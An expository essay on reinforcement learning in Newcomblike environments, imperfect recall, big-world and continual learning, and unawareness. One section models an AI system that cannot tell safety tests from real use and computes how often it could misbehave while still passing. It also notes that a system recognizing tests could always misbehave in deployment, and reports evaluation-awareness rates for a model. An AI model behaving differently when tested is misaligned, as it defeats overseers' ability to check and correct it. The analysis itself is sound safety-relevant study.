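In an MDP, what happens next depends on the action the agent takes, but not on how likely the agent was to take a different one. This assumption is reasonable for objects like nuts and cliffs, but it can fail when someone predicts what the agent will do, runs a copy of it, or inspects it and retrains it if they dislike what they find.

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car. Suppose its makers test a careful driving style against an aggressive one by choosing between them at random each morning. Other drivers don't know which style the car is using, so they treat it the same way every day, and the experiment may well favour careful driving. But if the makers then sell thousands of careful cars, people learn that these cars always give way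 and start cutting in front of them. Journeys get longer, and some of the safety benefit disappears. The experiment couldn't measure this effect because other drivers didn't know when the car was driving carefully.

Bell and colleagues call a world like this a Newcomblike decision process. It is an MDP in which the transition probabilities and rewards also depend on the policy, so p(s′, r | s, a) becomes p(s′, r | s, a, π).

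### Newcomb's problem as a learning task

The name comes from a puzzle by the physicist William Newcomb, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open one that contains $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty.

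Suppose the agent plays many rounds and takes only the closed box with probability p. The predictor knows p but can't foresee the choice in any one round, so it fills the closed box with probability p. The average rewards are:

| p | Closed box only | Both boxes | The policy as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.5 | 500,000 | 501,000 | 500,500 |
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 101,000 | 100,900 |
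| 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The last column is 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p), so the best policy is p = 1. But in every row, taking both boxes is worth 1,000 more than taking one. A learner that compares the values of the two actions will therefore take both boxes more often, and the predictor will fill the closed box less often. If the learner changes slowly enough for its values to keep up, it moves from the top row to the bottom one and ends up with 1,000 instead of 1,000,000, even though every change looks like an improvement.

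The Bellman equation for v* therefore fails here, because the best policy always takes the action with the lower value.

In most versions of the puzzle, the predictor predicts the action itself with some fixed accuracy. Bell and colleagues point out that this is an ordinary MDP. With 99% accuracy, taking one box earns 990,000 on average and taking both earns 11,000, so a value learner has no difficulty. They consider their own version more realistic for a computer program, because someone who has read the code may know the program's probabilities without knowing which action it will draw.

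### Where a value learner can settle

A policy is ratifiable if every action it takes has the highest value available to an agent that follows that policy. In the table, always taking both boxes is the only ratifiable policy.

Bell and colleagues prove that if a value learner's policy converges, it converges to a ratifiable one, provided the learner keeps trying every action and increasingly chooses the one it values most. Once the policy has converged, the learner's values become accurate for that policy. If another action were better, the learner would discover this and switch to it, so the policy would not have converged.

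A learner that stops experimenting only has to meet a weaker condition, which is that all the actions it still takes have the same value. Any policy that always takes the same action meets this condition. So a learner that has only ever taken the closed box can keep collecting 1,000,000, because it never discovers that taking both boxes would pay more.

An environment can also have several ratifiable policies. Suppose an agent plays against an opponent with the same policy, and each gets a reward of 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and 0 otherwise. Always choosing A and always choosing B are both ratifiable, although always choosing A gives twice the reward. If the agent chooses A less than a third of the time, B has the higher value, so a learner that starts in that range will tend towards always choosing B, the worse policy.

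Bell and colleagues prove that a ratifiable policy always exists if the world's response changes gradually with the policy, but a learner may be unable to reach it. In a puzzle called Death in Damascus, a man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death has gone to the city where he expects to find the man. If surviving is worth 10 and dying 0, the best policy is to toss a fair coin, which earns 5 on average. This is also the only ratifiable policy. A learner that takes its favourite action except for occasional experiments can't follow it, because it always favours one city, and it will keep switching which one.

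A softmax learner chooses each action with a probability that rises with the action's value, and makes its choices less random over time. In a version of the puzzle where the best policy is to go to Aleppo two times in three, Bell and colleagues found that such a learner reliably reached that policy if it reduced the randomness slowly. They also constructed a problem with three actions in which a softmax learner almost surely never settles.

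Failing to settle can even be an advantage. Suppose a learner in Newcomb's problem values each action at the average of all its past rewards, and that its rare experiments don't affect the predictor. It has been taking only the closed box, for 1,000,000 a round, when it tries both boxes and gets 1,001,000. It switches to both boxes, but the predictor has noticed the switch and the next round pays only 1,000. The average for both boxes is now 501,000, so the learner switches back. It needs about a thousand more successful experiments before taking both boxes has the higher average again. Its policy never settles, but it takes one box nearly all the time. The result that a value learner ends with 1,000 therefore applies to learners that keep experimenting and whose policies settle.

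### Should a choice count as evidence?

Causal decision theory judges an action by what it would cause. The money is already in the closed box or it isn't, so taking both boxes gains an extra 1,000 in either case. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news, which here is taking only the closed box, because an agent that learned it had done so would have reason to expect a million in it.

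The same disagreement arises when an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section against a copy of itself. Suppose each independently cooperates with probability p. Cooperating earns 3p on average and defecting earns 1 + 3p, but the policy as a whole earns 1 + 2p, which is highest if both always cooperate. A value learner that converges will defect and get 1 instead of 3.

Meulemans and colleagues defend evidential reasoning for agents that are part of their world, since copies of one program, or programs trained for similar tasks, tend to act alike. One agent's draw has no effect on the other's, as a causal theorist can point out, but the shared policy affects both. Causal reasoning also favours cooperating if the agent is choosing that policy, and taking one box if it is choosing a policy that a predictor will read before filling the box. The two theories still disagree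 about someone who faces the boxes once, after the predictor has finished, and had no earlier chance to choose a policy.

Even then, the agent may not know that the predictor has finished, because if the predictor works by simulating the agent, the agent might be the simulation. Suppose it gives this a probability of one half and cares about how much the real agent gets. Taking only the closed box is then equally likely to cause the real agent to gain 1,000,000 or to lose 1,000. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) examines when causal reasoning with beliefs of this kind agrees with the best policy chosen in advance. In *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021) use environments that simulate the agent to test self-reflection. They argue that an agent needs to reflect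 on itself to do well in many of them.

### The absent-minded driver

An agent's policy can also matter because the agent will use it again without knowing it has already used it. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe a man in a bar planning his drive home. To get home, he has to take the second motorway exit, which is worth 4. The first exit leads to a dangerous area, worth 0, and if he misses both he will spend the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and he won't remember whether he has already passed one.

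He can't plan to do different things at the two exits. If he always leaves he gets 0, and if he always continues he gets 1. Suppose he continues with probability p each time. He gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so his expected reward is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it is 4/3. Tossing a fair coin would give him 1.25.

Now suppose he arrives at an exit. He passes the first exit on every trip and reaches the second on two trips out of three, so the probability that he is at the first is 1/(1 + 2/3) = 0.6. If he reconsiders and adopts a new probability p from here on, he expects

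0.6(4p − 3p²) + 0.4(p + 4(1 − p))

His original p of 2/3 gives 1.6, but p = 1/3 gives 1.8, so he now seems to have a reason to change his plan. Yet he already knew in the bar that he would reach an exit, and his preferences haven't changed. Piccione and Rubinstein call this a paradox.

No general policy averages 1.8. The driver's 0.4 chance of being at the second exit depends on his continuing with probability 2/3 at the first. If he reconsiders in the same way at every exit, he continues with probability 1/3 from the start and averages 1. Piccione and Rubinstein calculate that the only policy he would not want to revise in this way is to leave with probability 5/9. That policy averages about 1.19, which is still less than he would average with the plan he made in the bar.

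### What can he change at the exit?

Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is a paradox. In their view, the driver at one exit can decide only what to do there, and has to take his behaviour at the other exit as given. Suppose he expects to continue with probability 2/3 at the other exit. Leaving now is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing is worth

0.6(4 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3) + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6

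The two are equal, so he has no reason to depart from his plan. Piccione and Rubinstein had already considered this approach and proved that the best plan always passes this test.

*The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* replies that holding the driver's action at the other exit fixed is only one possible assumption. If he changes his mind at this exit, he has no obvious reason to expect to act differently at the next, which will look the same. The paper also points out that the driver might have no way of randomizing. Suppose he plans to continue. At an exit, he thinks he is equally likely to be at either one, so he expects 2 from leaving and 1 from continuing, and he should leave. But if his plan is to leave, he must be at the first exit, so he should continue. Neither action passes the test that Aumann and his co-authors propose.

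A change in the driver's probabilities is not itself a mistake. *The Forgetful Passenger* (Aumann, Hart and Perry, 1997) describes a car that leaves at each of two identical exits with probability one half. A passenger who can't tell the exits apart is offered a ticket for $30 that pays $100 if the car passes both. At the start, the chance of this is a quarter, so the ticket loses $5 on average. At an exit, he should put the chance at a third and buy. Buying at every exit earns him an average of $5 a trip, because on half the trips he reaches the second exit and buys another ticket there, when the chance has risen to a half.

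Wei Dai (2009), in a forum post also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, asks why the driver shouldn't remember or recalculate his original plan at each exit and follow it. The test of changing one action at a time is more complicated, and in some problems it also accepts inferior policies, as the game with A and B shows. Piccione and Rubinstein agree that committing to the best plan is the right norm, so the dispute makes little difference to a designer, who can program the car to continue two times in three. It matters more when describing a driver who may reconsider, because he would leave a third of the time on one account and five ninths on the other.

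Suppose a learner drives home every night, continuing at each exit with probability p, and credits each choice at an exit with the final reward for the trip. Its average reward is 4p/(1 + p) for leaving and (4 − 2p)/(1 + p) for continuing. These are equal at p = 2/3, so the best policy is ratifiable here, unlike in Newcomb's problem. A TD learner does worse. After passing the first exit, it updates towards its value for "at an exit", which mixes the two exits. Its values for leaving and continuing are equal at p = 1/3, where its average reward per trip is only 1.

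### Tests and other learners

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, connect the driver's problem with safety tests of AI systems. A test in simulation is informative only if the system can't tell it from real use and doesn't remember whether it has been tested before. Some Volkswagen diesel cars contained software that recognized emissions tests, which led to a scandal in 2015.

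The driver's rewards can describe such a test. Suppose an AI system gets 0 if it misbehaves in the test, because its developers then retrain it. If it passes, then in real use it gets 4 for misbehaving and 1 for behaving well. If it can't tell the two situations apart, its best policy is to misbehave a third of the time. With n tests before release, its expected reward for behaving well with probability p is 4pⁿ − 3pⁿ⁺¹. The best policy is then to misbehave one time in nine if there are two tests, and never if there are three or more. A system that recognizes the tests can get 4 however many there are.

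In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro, shown one transcript from a test and one from ordinary use, would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. More recent models may do better. But a model that can identify a test when asked may not notice one unprompted, and a model that does notice may still behave the same way.

Other learners respond to an agent's policy more gradually. Meulemans and colleagues point out that standard model-free learning improves a policy using past data, which works if the world stays the same. But other learners may have changed by the time the agent has adapted to them. Some methods therefore predict how an agent's actions will affect what the others learn, but often assume that the others aren't making such predictions themselves.

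Bell and colleagues tested learners on rock-paper-scissors with a win worth 1 and a loss worth −10, against an opponent that always chose its moves with the same probabilities as the learner. The learners kept switching between actions, and in one set of runs each phase lasted longer than the one before. Bell and colleagues believe these learners never settle, but have not proved it.

Game theory covers many such cases, but it usually assumes that the other players respond in the way that is best for them. But people on the road may overreact to a rare kind of crash, or rely on a crude idea of how self-driving cars behave. A Newcomblike decision process can include any response, though the modeller still has to find out what the response is.

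### Putting the policy into the state

Including the policy in an MDP's state restores the Markov property, but it doesn't solve Newcomb's problem by itself. In the state "p = 1", taking both boxes still earns 1,000 more in that round. The agent also has to be able to choose its policy as an action. If the action is "adopt p", its reward is 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p), and a learner that tries several values of p will find that 1 is best.

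Comparing policies by their results is easy when the agent has only a single number to choose, but harder when it has to choose an action for every state. An agent with two actions in each of ten states has 1,024 deterministic policies, and one with a hundred states has more than 10³⁰. If the agent can randomize, it has infinitely many. It also has to keep each policy long enough for others to respond before it can judge the result, and it can no longer improve its policy one action at a time, which is the main advantage of the Bellman equation.

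Tewolde and colleagues note that finding the best policy for an agent that forgets is NP-hard, so there is probably no method that is fast on every large problem. A commercial program that guarantees the best answer failed on all but tiny examples. Their faster methods look for policies that can't be improved by changing a single action, but these may not be the best policies.

Bell and colleagues mention learning a function that predicts the return of any policy, but leave open whether this is practical. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built an agent that judges each policy by its worst result across the possibilities it can't assign probabilities to. They report that it finds the best strategy in Newcomb's problem, but their program handles only decision problems in which the state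 doesn't change.

Often a summary of the agent's past behaviour is enough to describe such a world. Suppose the predictor fills the closed box with a probability equal to the share of the last ten rounds in which the agent took only that box. If the state includes those ten choices, the problem is an ordinary MDP. Taking only the closed box costs 1,000 now but adds 100,000 to its expected contents in each of the next ten rounds. An agent with a discount factor above about 0.01 should therefore take one box, and Q-learning can discover this.

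The self-driving car's state could similarly include its reputation. But people judge one car by what others of the same model have done, so a single car has little effect on how they treat it. The makers would do better to treat the whole fleet as the agent. A record of past actions is also not enough if someone has read the agent's code, because they can then correctly predict what the agent will do before it has done anything.

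## Describing an agent in a world larger than itself

A self-driving car doesn't have enough memory to store a model of every driver it might meet. In 2024 Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton named the general idea the big world hypothesis. They argue that in many decision problems the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent can neither observe the world's full state nor represent the best action in every state.

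Noughts and crosses is a small world. A program can store the right move for each of the game's few thousand positions, and then it has nothing left to learn. In a big world, the agent doesn't have enough memory to do this, so it has to use an approximation. One that works well in the part of the world the agent is in today may work poorly where it is tomorrow. If the hypothesis is right, then, there is no fixed solution at which the agent could stop learning.

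Javed and Sutton argue that faster computers won't solve the problem because the world grows too. Better computers come with sensors that deliver more data, and other agents also get larger. *Embedded World-Models*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a reason that doesn't depend on these trends. An agent is part of its world, so a complete model of the world would have to include a complete model of the agent, which would be as big as the agent.

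A fixed solution can still work in a world much larger than the agent. A thermostat can use one simple rule for years because almost nothing in the world affects the temperature of its room. The hypothesis matters only if the details an agent can't represent affect its reward.

### Guessing the colour of a square

An agent can benefit from continuing to learn even if the world never changes. Sutton, Koop and Silver gave an example in *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments* (2007). In it, a learner that tracks, meaning it keeps adjusting its answer to recent experience, does better than any learner that converges, meaning it settles on one answer.

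Here is a version with numbers. Twenty squares form a ring, with ten black squares in a row followed by ten white ones. At each step, the learner looks at the colour of its square with probability one half, and otherwise moves one square left or right at random. Before each look it has to guess the colour, on a scale from 0 for white to 1 for black, and it pays the square of its error. It can't tell where it is, and it can store only one number, V, which it updates after each look:

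V ← V + η (colour − V)

Half the squares are black, so the best fixed guess is 0.5, which costs 0.25 per look. But the learner moves slowly, and two looks in a row show the same colour about 94% of the time. The last column of this table shows what would happen if a coin toss decided the colour at every look:

| Step size η | Average cost on the ring | Average cost with coin tosses |
|---|---|---|
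| Fixed guess of 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.50 |

A learner that could tell the squares apart and store twenty numbers would converge to perfect guesses. The tracking learner can store only one number, so it keeps adjusting that number to suit the part of the ring it is in. This helps only because neighbouring squares tend to match. With coin tosses, recent looks don't help predict the next one, and tracking adds noise.

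Sutton and colleagues found the same advantage in a larger test, using TD learning to play Go. Juneja (2020), summarizing the paper, mentions positions on a 5 × 5 board where the tracking player found the right move and the converging player missed it, although both represented the board the same way.

### When has an agent stopped learning?

To say that the best agents in some world never stop learning, we need a test for whether an agent has stopped. Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, build one in steps:

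1. Choose a set of policies, which they call a basis. For the ring, this could be all the fixed guesses from 0 to 1.
2. Describe the agent as switching between members of the basis as its history grows. The tracking learner switches to a new guess after almost every look.
3. The agent has stopped if, after some history that could really occur, it acts like one member of the basis for ever.
4. An agent that never stops in this sense is a continual learning agent. A problem is one of continual reinforcement learning if all the best agents for it are of this kind.

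The ring passes the test, because any agent that settles on a fixed guess loses 0.25 per look from then on. Abel and colleagues' own example is an environment that contains ten MDPs and has a one in a thousand chance at each step of switching to another. The agent can't see which MDP is active. A Q-learner with a constant step size of 0.1 earned more reward on average than one whose step size shrank to zero. They call this result unsurprising.

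Under this definition, whether a learner counts as still learning depends on the choice of basis. With a step size of 1, V is the colour the learner saw last, so the learner follows one unchanging rule, "guess the last colour". If we add this rule to the basis, the learner counts as having stopped learning from the start. Abel and colleagues prove that, apart from a special case, some other choice of basis always turns a continual problem into an ordinary one.

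They reply that designers aren't free to choose any basis. An engineer's basis might be every setting of the weights in a network that fits on her computer, and she can see whether the weights are still changing. They also conjecture that any definition of learning needs some arbitrary reference point. The reply is a good one for the engineer, but for a squirrel, the modeller has to decide what counts as a weight. A squirrel that always checks yesterday's food patch first could be learning every day or following an inherited rule with one day's memory, and its behaviour fits both descriptions. A neuroscientist might choose between them by finding out whether connections in its brain change from day to day.

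It is also harder to judge how well an agent is doing when there is no best policy to aim at. In *Three Dogmas*, Abel and colleagues identify treating learning as a search for a solution as the second dogma, and ask how to measure progress when no optimal solution can be found. In *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Bowling and Elelimy (2025) go further and reject MDPs, optimal policies, the expected sum of rewards as the main measure, and test environments divided into episodes. They argue that each of these supports the others, which makes it hard to replace only one.

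Bowling and Elelimy connect their proposal with hindsight rationality, which roughly means asking whether the agent would have done better, over the experience it actually had, by changing its behaviour in some systematic way. On the ring, a learner with a step size of 0.1 fails this test because a step size of 0.5 would have cut its loss by almost half. The test doesn't require knowing the best possible policy.

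### An agent made of cells

In all these examples, someone limits the agent by hand, allowing it only one number or a network of a certain size. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) instead want the limit to follow from the agent's place in the world.

Their example is John Conway's Game of Life. The world is an infinite grid of cells, each on or off. A cell is on at each step if exactly three of its eight neighbours were on at the previous step, or if the cell was already on and exactly two neighbours were. This world is universal, meaning it can carry out any computation given a suitable starting pattern. It is also local, because each cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its neighbours. Lewandowski and colleagues call any world with both properties a universal-local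 environment. They use the game only to illustrate that such environments exist, and don't suggest programming an agent in it.

An agent in such a world is a finite block of cells. If the block is 10 by 10, its state after one step depends on its current state and the 44 cells around it, and its state after two steps depends on its current state and 96 surrounding cells. If the agent's inputs are exactly the surrounding cells that can affect its interior over some number of steps, then the rest of the grid is a POMDP for the agent, with countably infinitely many states. The agent is a bounded agent of the kind described earlier.

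The proof derives the line between agent and environment from the physics of the world, whereas in earlier sections a modeller had to draw it. But the result depends heavily on the condition on inputs. Suppose a moving pattern hits the block and scrambles it. The collision came in through the surrounding cells, so formally it was an observation, and the scrambled block is the agent's new internal state. Demski and Garrabrant's hammer would also be an observation. The theorem covers such events but doesn't determine whether the agent survives them.

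A finite agent's size limits what it can do. A block whose interior has ten cells has 1,024 possible internal states, so with unchanging input it must start repeating itself within 1,024 steps. A larger block can do more, but it is always smaller than the grid around it.

### A goal that requires learning

Lewandowski and colleagues then propose a goal for these agents, which they call interactivity. Let K(x) be the length of the shortest program that prints x. Interactivity is

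K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour, given past behaviour)

It is high if what the agent does next is complicated but its past makes it predictable. Some rough values for an agent's next 1,000 actions, each of which is 0 or 1, are:

| Next 1,000 actions | Bits needed | Bits needed given the past | Interactivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 0 | Few | Few | Near 0 |
| New coin tosses | About 1,000 | About 1,000 | Near 0 |
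| A repeat of the last 1,000 coin tosses | About 1,000 | Few | About 1,000 |

They prove that an agent's capacity limits its interactivity and that a larger agent can reach higher interactivity. They also suggest that interactivity measures an ability to keep adapting, a thesis they call speculative. The last row is a problem for this thesis. An agent could store 1,000 coin tosses and repeat them forever, and it would score about as high as its memory allows without adapting to anything.

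K is generally impossible to compute, so the program uses prediction errors instead. A value function predicts the agent's future behaviour. The program works out the next few steps in advance and runs two copies of the value function over them, one frozen and one that keeps learning. Interactivity is the frozen copy's total squared TD error minus the learning copy's.

An agent that stops learning is provably worse off under this measure. But if the value function stops learning, the two copies are identical and the difference is 0 by definition. The theorem therefore shows that an agent rewarded for learning has to keep learning, but not that an agent that wants nuts or a warm room has to do so in a big world.

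In the experiments, each action was a list of 1,000 numbers, and the agent saw only its own last action. Its policy was a neural network with up to four layers. Networks with the usual nonlinear units (ReLU) soon lost their interactivity, and their actions had no predictable structure. Deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply and add, kept their interactivity and produced something like a slowly changing wave. Wider linear networks did slightly better and deeper ones much better, although their scores also fluctuated more.

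The result is surprising because stacking linear layers doesn't let a network represent anything that a single linear layer couldn't. Lewandowski and colleagues suggest that the extra layers let the network change faster. They acknowledge that their training method becomes unstable in deep networks, which may explain part of the gap. The experiment shows that a common kind of network had trouble continually adapting to its own changes. Because the agent had no outside world, the experiment didn't test how either kind would cope with other drivers or the weather.

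### Learning from one long stream

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton argue that the next large advances in AI will come from agents that learn mainly from their own experience. Language models have learned mostly from human text and applied it in short conversations, carrying little over from one to the next. Silver and Sutton expect human data to yield less and less improvement in fields such as mathematics and science. They propose agents that learn from one stream of experience for months or years, act through more than text, and get rewards from measurable effects in the world. A health assistant, for instance, could track someone's sleep and exercise through a wearable device and adjust its advice over years.

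Silver and Sutton's best evidence is AlphaProof, a system that learned to prove mathematical theorems. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated about a hundred million more through reinforcement learning. This shows that an agent's own experience can take it well beyond human examples. But a proof checker can establish with certainty within moments whether a proof is correct, and a failed proof has almost no consequences. The health assistant can't try fifty sleep schedules in a week, may wait years to learn whether its advice worked, and could do harm in the meantime. Silver and Sutton accept that physical experience is slow, and see this as a natural limit on how fast such agents could improve.

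### Mistakes that nobody can take back

An agent that learns by trying things must be able to survive its mistakes. Suppose a new agent faces two doors. In world A, the left door leads to a reward of 1 at every step forever, and the right door leads to a reward of 0 at every step forever. In world B, the rewards are swapped. Hutter discusses a pair of worlds like this and calls the two outcomes heaven and hell.

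The agent has no experience to learn from before it chooses. Let q be the probability that it picks the left door. Its expected reward per step is q in world A and 1 − q in world B. These add up to 1, so at least one is ½ or less, whatever the learning algorithm. Yet each world has a policy that earns 1 per step. With ten doors and ten worlds, the agent's expected reward per step in at least one world is 0.1 or less.

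Theorems guaranteeing that a learner will do nearly as well as the best policy must therefore exclude such traps or weaken the guarantee. They usually exclude traps by assuming that the agent can always get back to where it was. If it can return from the wrong door in 100 steps, it misses about 100 rewards, or 1% of what it could earn in 10,000 steps.

A weaker standard is that the agent will eventually act as well as possible from wherever it has ended up. An agent behind the wrong door meets this standard easily, because every policy there earns 0. But Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Hutter argued in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2021) that meeting it in every computable world requires an agent to explore so much that it will eventually be destroyed or disabled, if that is possible in its world.

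We could instead ask only that the agent act well according to its own beliefs. Suppose a squirrel gets a reward of 1 per step and finds an unfamiliar berry that would either raise its reward to 1.05 for ever or kill it. If the squirrel thinks the chance of death is 1%, eating the berry is worth 0.99 × 1.05 ≈ 1.04 per step, so it should eat. At 6%, eating is worth 0.987, so it should leave the berry alone. Either choice is rational given its belief, but the squirrel can't check its estimate without risking its life. The matching-pennies players in an earlier section never tested their false beliefs for the same reason.

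Outside help is the only one of these remedies that gets the agent through the right door in both worlds. In Vanessa Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning (2019), the agent can hand a decision to an adviser who avoids traps and sometimes takes the best action. The agent learns from the adviser's choices which actions are safe. Young rats do something similar when they prefer foods they have smelled on other rats' breath. An inherited fear of snakes also works like advice. Animals without it were more likely to be killed, so the fear spread.

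Treating the whole population as the agent changes the problem again. If two squirrels try different doors, one of them will be fine, and any squirrel that can watch them learns which door to take. This is a good policy for a species or a fleet of cheap robots, but not for the squirrel that takes the wrong door.

### Outcomes nobody has thought of

The agent at the doors at least knows which outcomes are possible. Leonard Savage, who laid the foundations of modern decision theory in 1954, thought his theory applied only to what he called small worlds, where people have already listed the states and consequences that matter. He considered it ridiculous to ask anyone to plan a whole life in advance by considering every possible state of the world.

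Savage's example is a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. Suppose each egg in the omelette is worth 1, and washing an extra saucer costs 0.2:

| | Sixth egg is good | Sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | 6 | 0 |
| Break it into a saucer first | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| Throw it away | 5 | 5 |

The cook should use the bowl if the chance of a rotten egg is below 4%, throw the egg away if the chance is above 80%, and use the saucer in between. These thresholds are correct for the small world in the table, but the table has no column for an egg that looks fine and gives the guests food poisoning.

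Being unaware of a possibility is different from considering it and giving it a probability of 0. A cook who has never heard of food poisoning has no probability for it to update, so she can't use Bayes' rule to work out what to believe when she first hears of it. In 2013, Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for this case, called reverse Bayesianism, under which the odds between the old possibilities should stay the same when someone discovers a new one.

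Suppose a squirrel believes that 80% of nuts are sound and 20% are hollow, and then discovers that nuts can also contain worms. If it now gives worms a probability of 10%, reverse Bayesianism sets the others at 72% and 18%, which keeps their odds at 4 to 1. The rule has this name because ordinary Bayesian updating would reverse the change. If the squirrel learned that a nut had no worm, its probabilities for that nut would return to 80% and 20%.

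The rule doesn't specify how likely the squirrel should think worms are. In a later version (2017), Karni and Vierø add an outcome that amounts to "none of the above", so people can expect to be surprised and decide how much they would mind. For example, someone moving abroad may have no idea what will go wrong but can still set some money aside for it.

Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson (2021) argue that the odds between old possibilities should sometimes change when we discover a new one. Suppose your partner says she has to work late, and you then see her going into your best friend's house. You think they are probably having an affair, though they might just be close friends. Then somebody suggests something you hadn't considered, that they could be planning your surprise birthday party. An affair should now seem less likely compared with friendship, because friendship now explains the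 secrecy better. A defender could limit the rule to possibilities that the discovery doesn't affect, but then we need another way to identify them.

Model-free learners avoid part of this problem because they don't list outcomes. A Q-learner that gets a reward of −2 from a wormy nut lowers the value of the action, as it would after any reward lower than expected, and it can do this without representing worms. But it can't prepare for the first worm, and it can't choose an action outside the list it was given.

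A discovery about the world can also make it unclear what an agent's goal refers to. MIRI calls this an "ontological crisis" and lists it among the problems of embedded agents. Someone who promises to protect every fish in a bay, and then learns that dolphins are not fish, has to decide whether the promise covers dolphins. Once an agent learned the same fact, a reward function defined in terms of fish would stop counting dolphins, whether or not its designer wanted that.

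### Can an algorithm tell what matters?

Savage left the choice of small world to the person. Johannes Jaeger and colleagues, including the cognitive scientist John Vervaeke and the philosopher Denis Walsh, argue in *Naturalizing relevance realization* (2024) that every organism can make this choice and that no algorithm can fully capture it.

Jaeger and colleagues argue that an algorithm can start only when the problem is well defined, because it works on symbols, by rules, towards a result that somebody has specified. An organism lives in what they call, following Savage's distinction, a large world, where most problems are not well defined. Before it can solve one, it has to pick out what is relevant. A program written to do this would need a list of features to choose from and a standard for choosing, and both would already reflect a judgement about what is relevant. Another program could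 make that judgement, but it would need a list and a standard of its own.

Jaeger and colleagues argue that organisms escape this regress because they build and maintain themselves. A bacterium must take in food to survive, so sugar matters to it without anyone first defining a problem. This is close to the enactive view of the cell described earlier. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that agency and cognition are not fundamentally computational, in either bacteria or people.

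One reply is that a bacterium consists of molecules, so a large enough computer could simulate it if physics is computable. The simulated bacterium would swim towards simulated sugar for the same reasons as the real one. Jaeger and colleagues could answer that a simulated bacterium doesn't really feed or maintain itself, just as a simulated storm doesn't make anything wet. That may be right about whether the simulation is alive, but it doesn't show that a real bacterium does anything a computer couldn't reproduce.

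The Game of Life also shows that living in a large world doesn't make an agent non-computable. A block of cells can never represent the infinite grid around it, and nobody gives it a list of relevant features, yet one short rule determines everything it does. Jaeger and colleagues could say that such a block has no stake in what happens to it. But some patterns copy themselves, so a defender of computation can ask what a self-maintaining pattern of cells would lack that a bacterium has.

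Another reply is that although the regress shows that no program can justify its choice of features from nothing, organisms don't do that either. They inherit their first sense of what matters from ancestors that survived, and it can be badly wrong. Male jewel beetles in Australia try to mate with brown beer bottles, which resemble large females. A neural network also starts with features and a reward that it didn't choose, and learns from experience which combinations of features matter. The remaining difference is that evolution supplied the beetle's starting point and a designer supplied the network's, which doesn't affect what an algorithm can do.

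Jaeger and colleagues have a stronger case for their more modest claim that a fixed list of states, actions and rewards leaves out part of what organisms do. A modeller who studied squirrels in a forest would not have listed "hang upside down from a wire and shake the seeds out of a plastic tube" as an action, but squirrels in gardens with bird feeders often do this. The example shows that the modeller's list was too short, but it doesn't show that no algorithm could have extended it.
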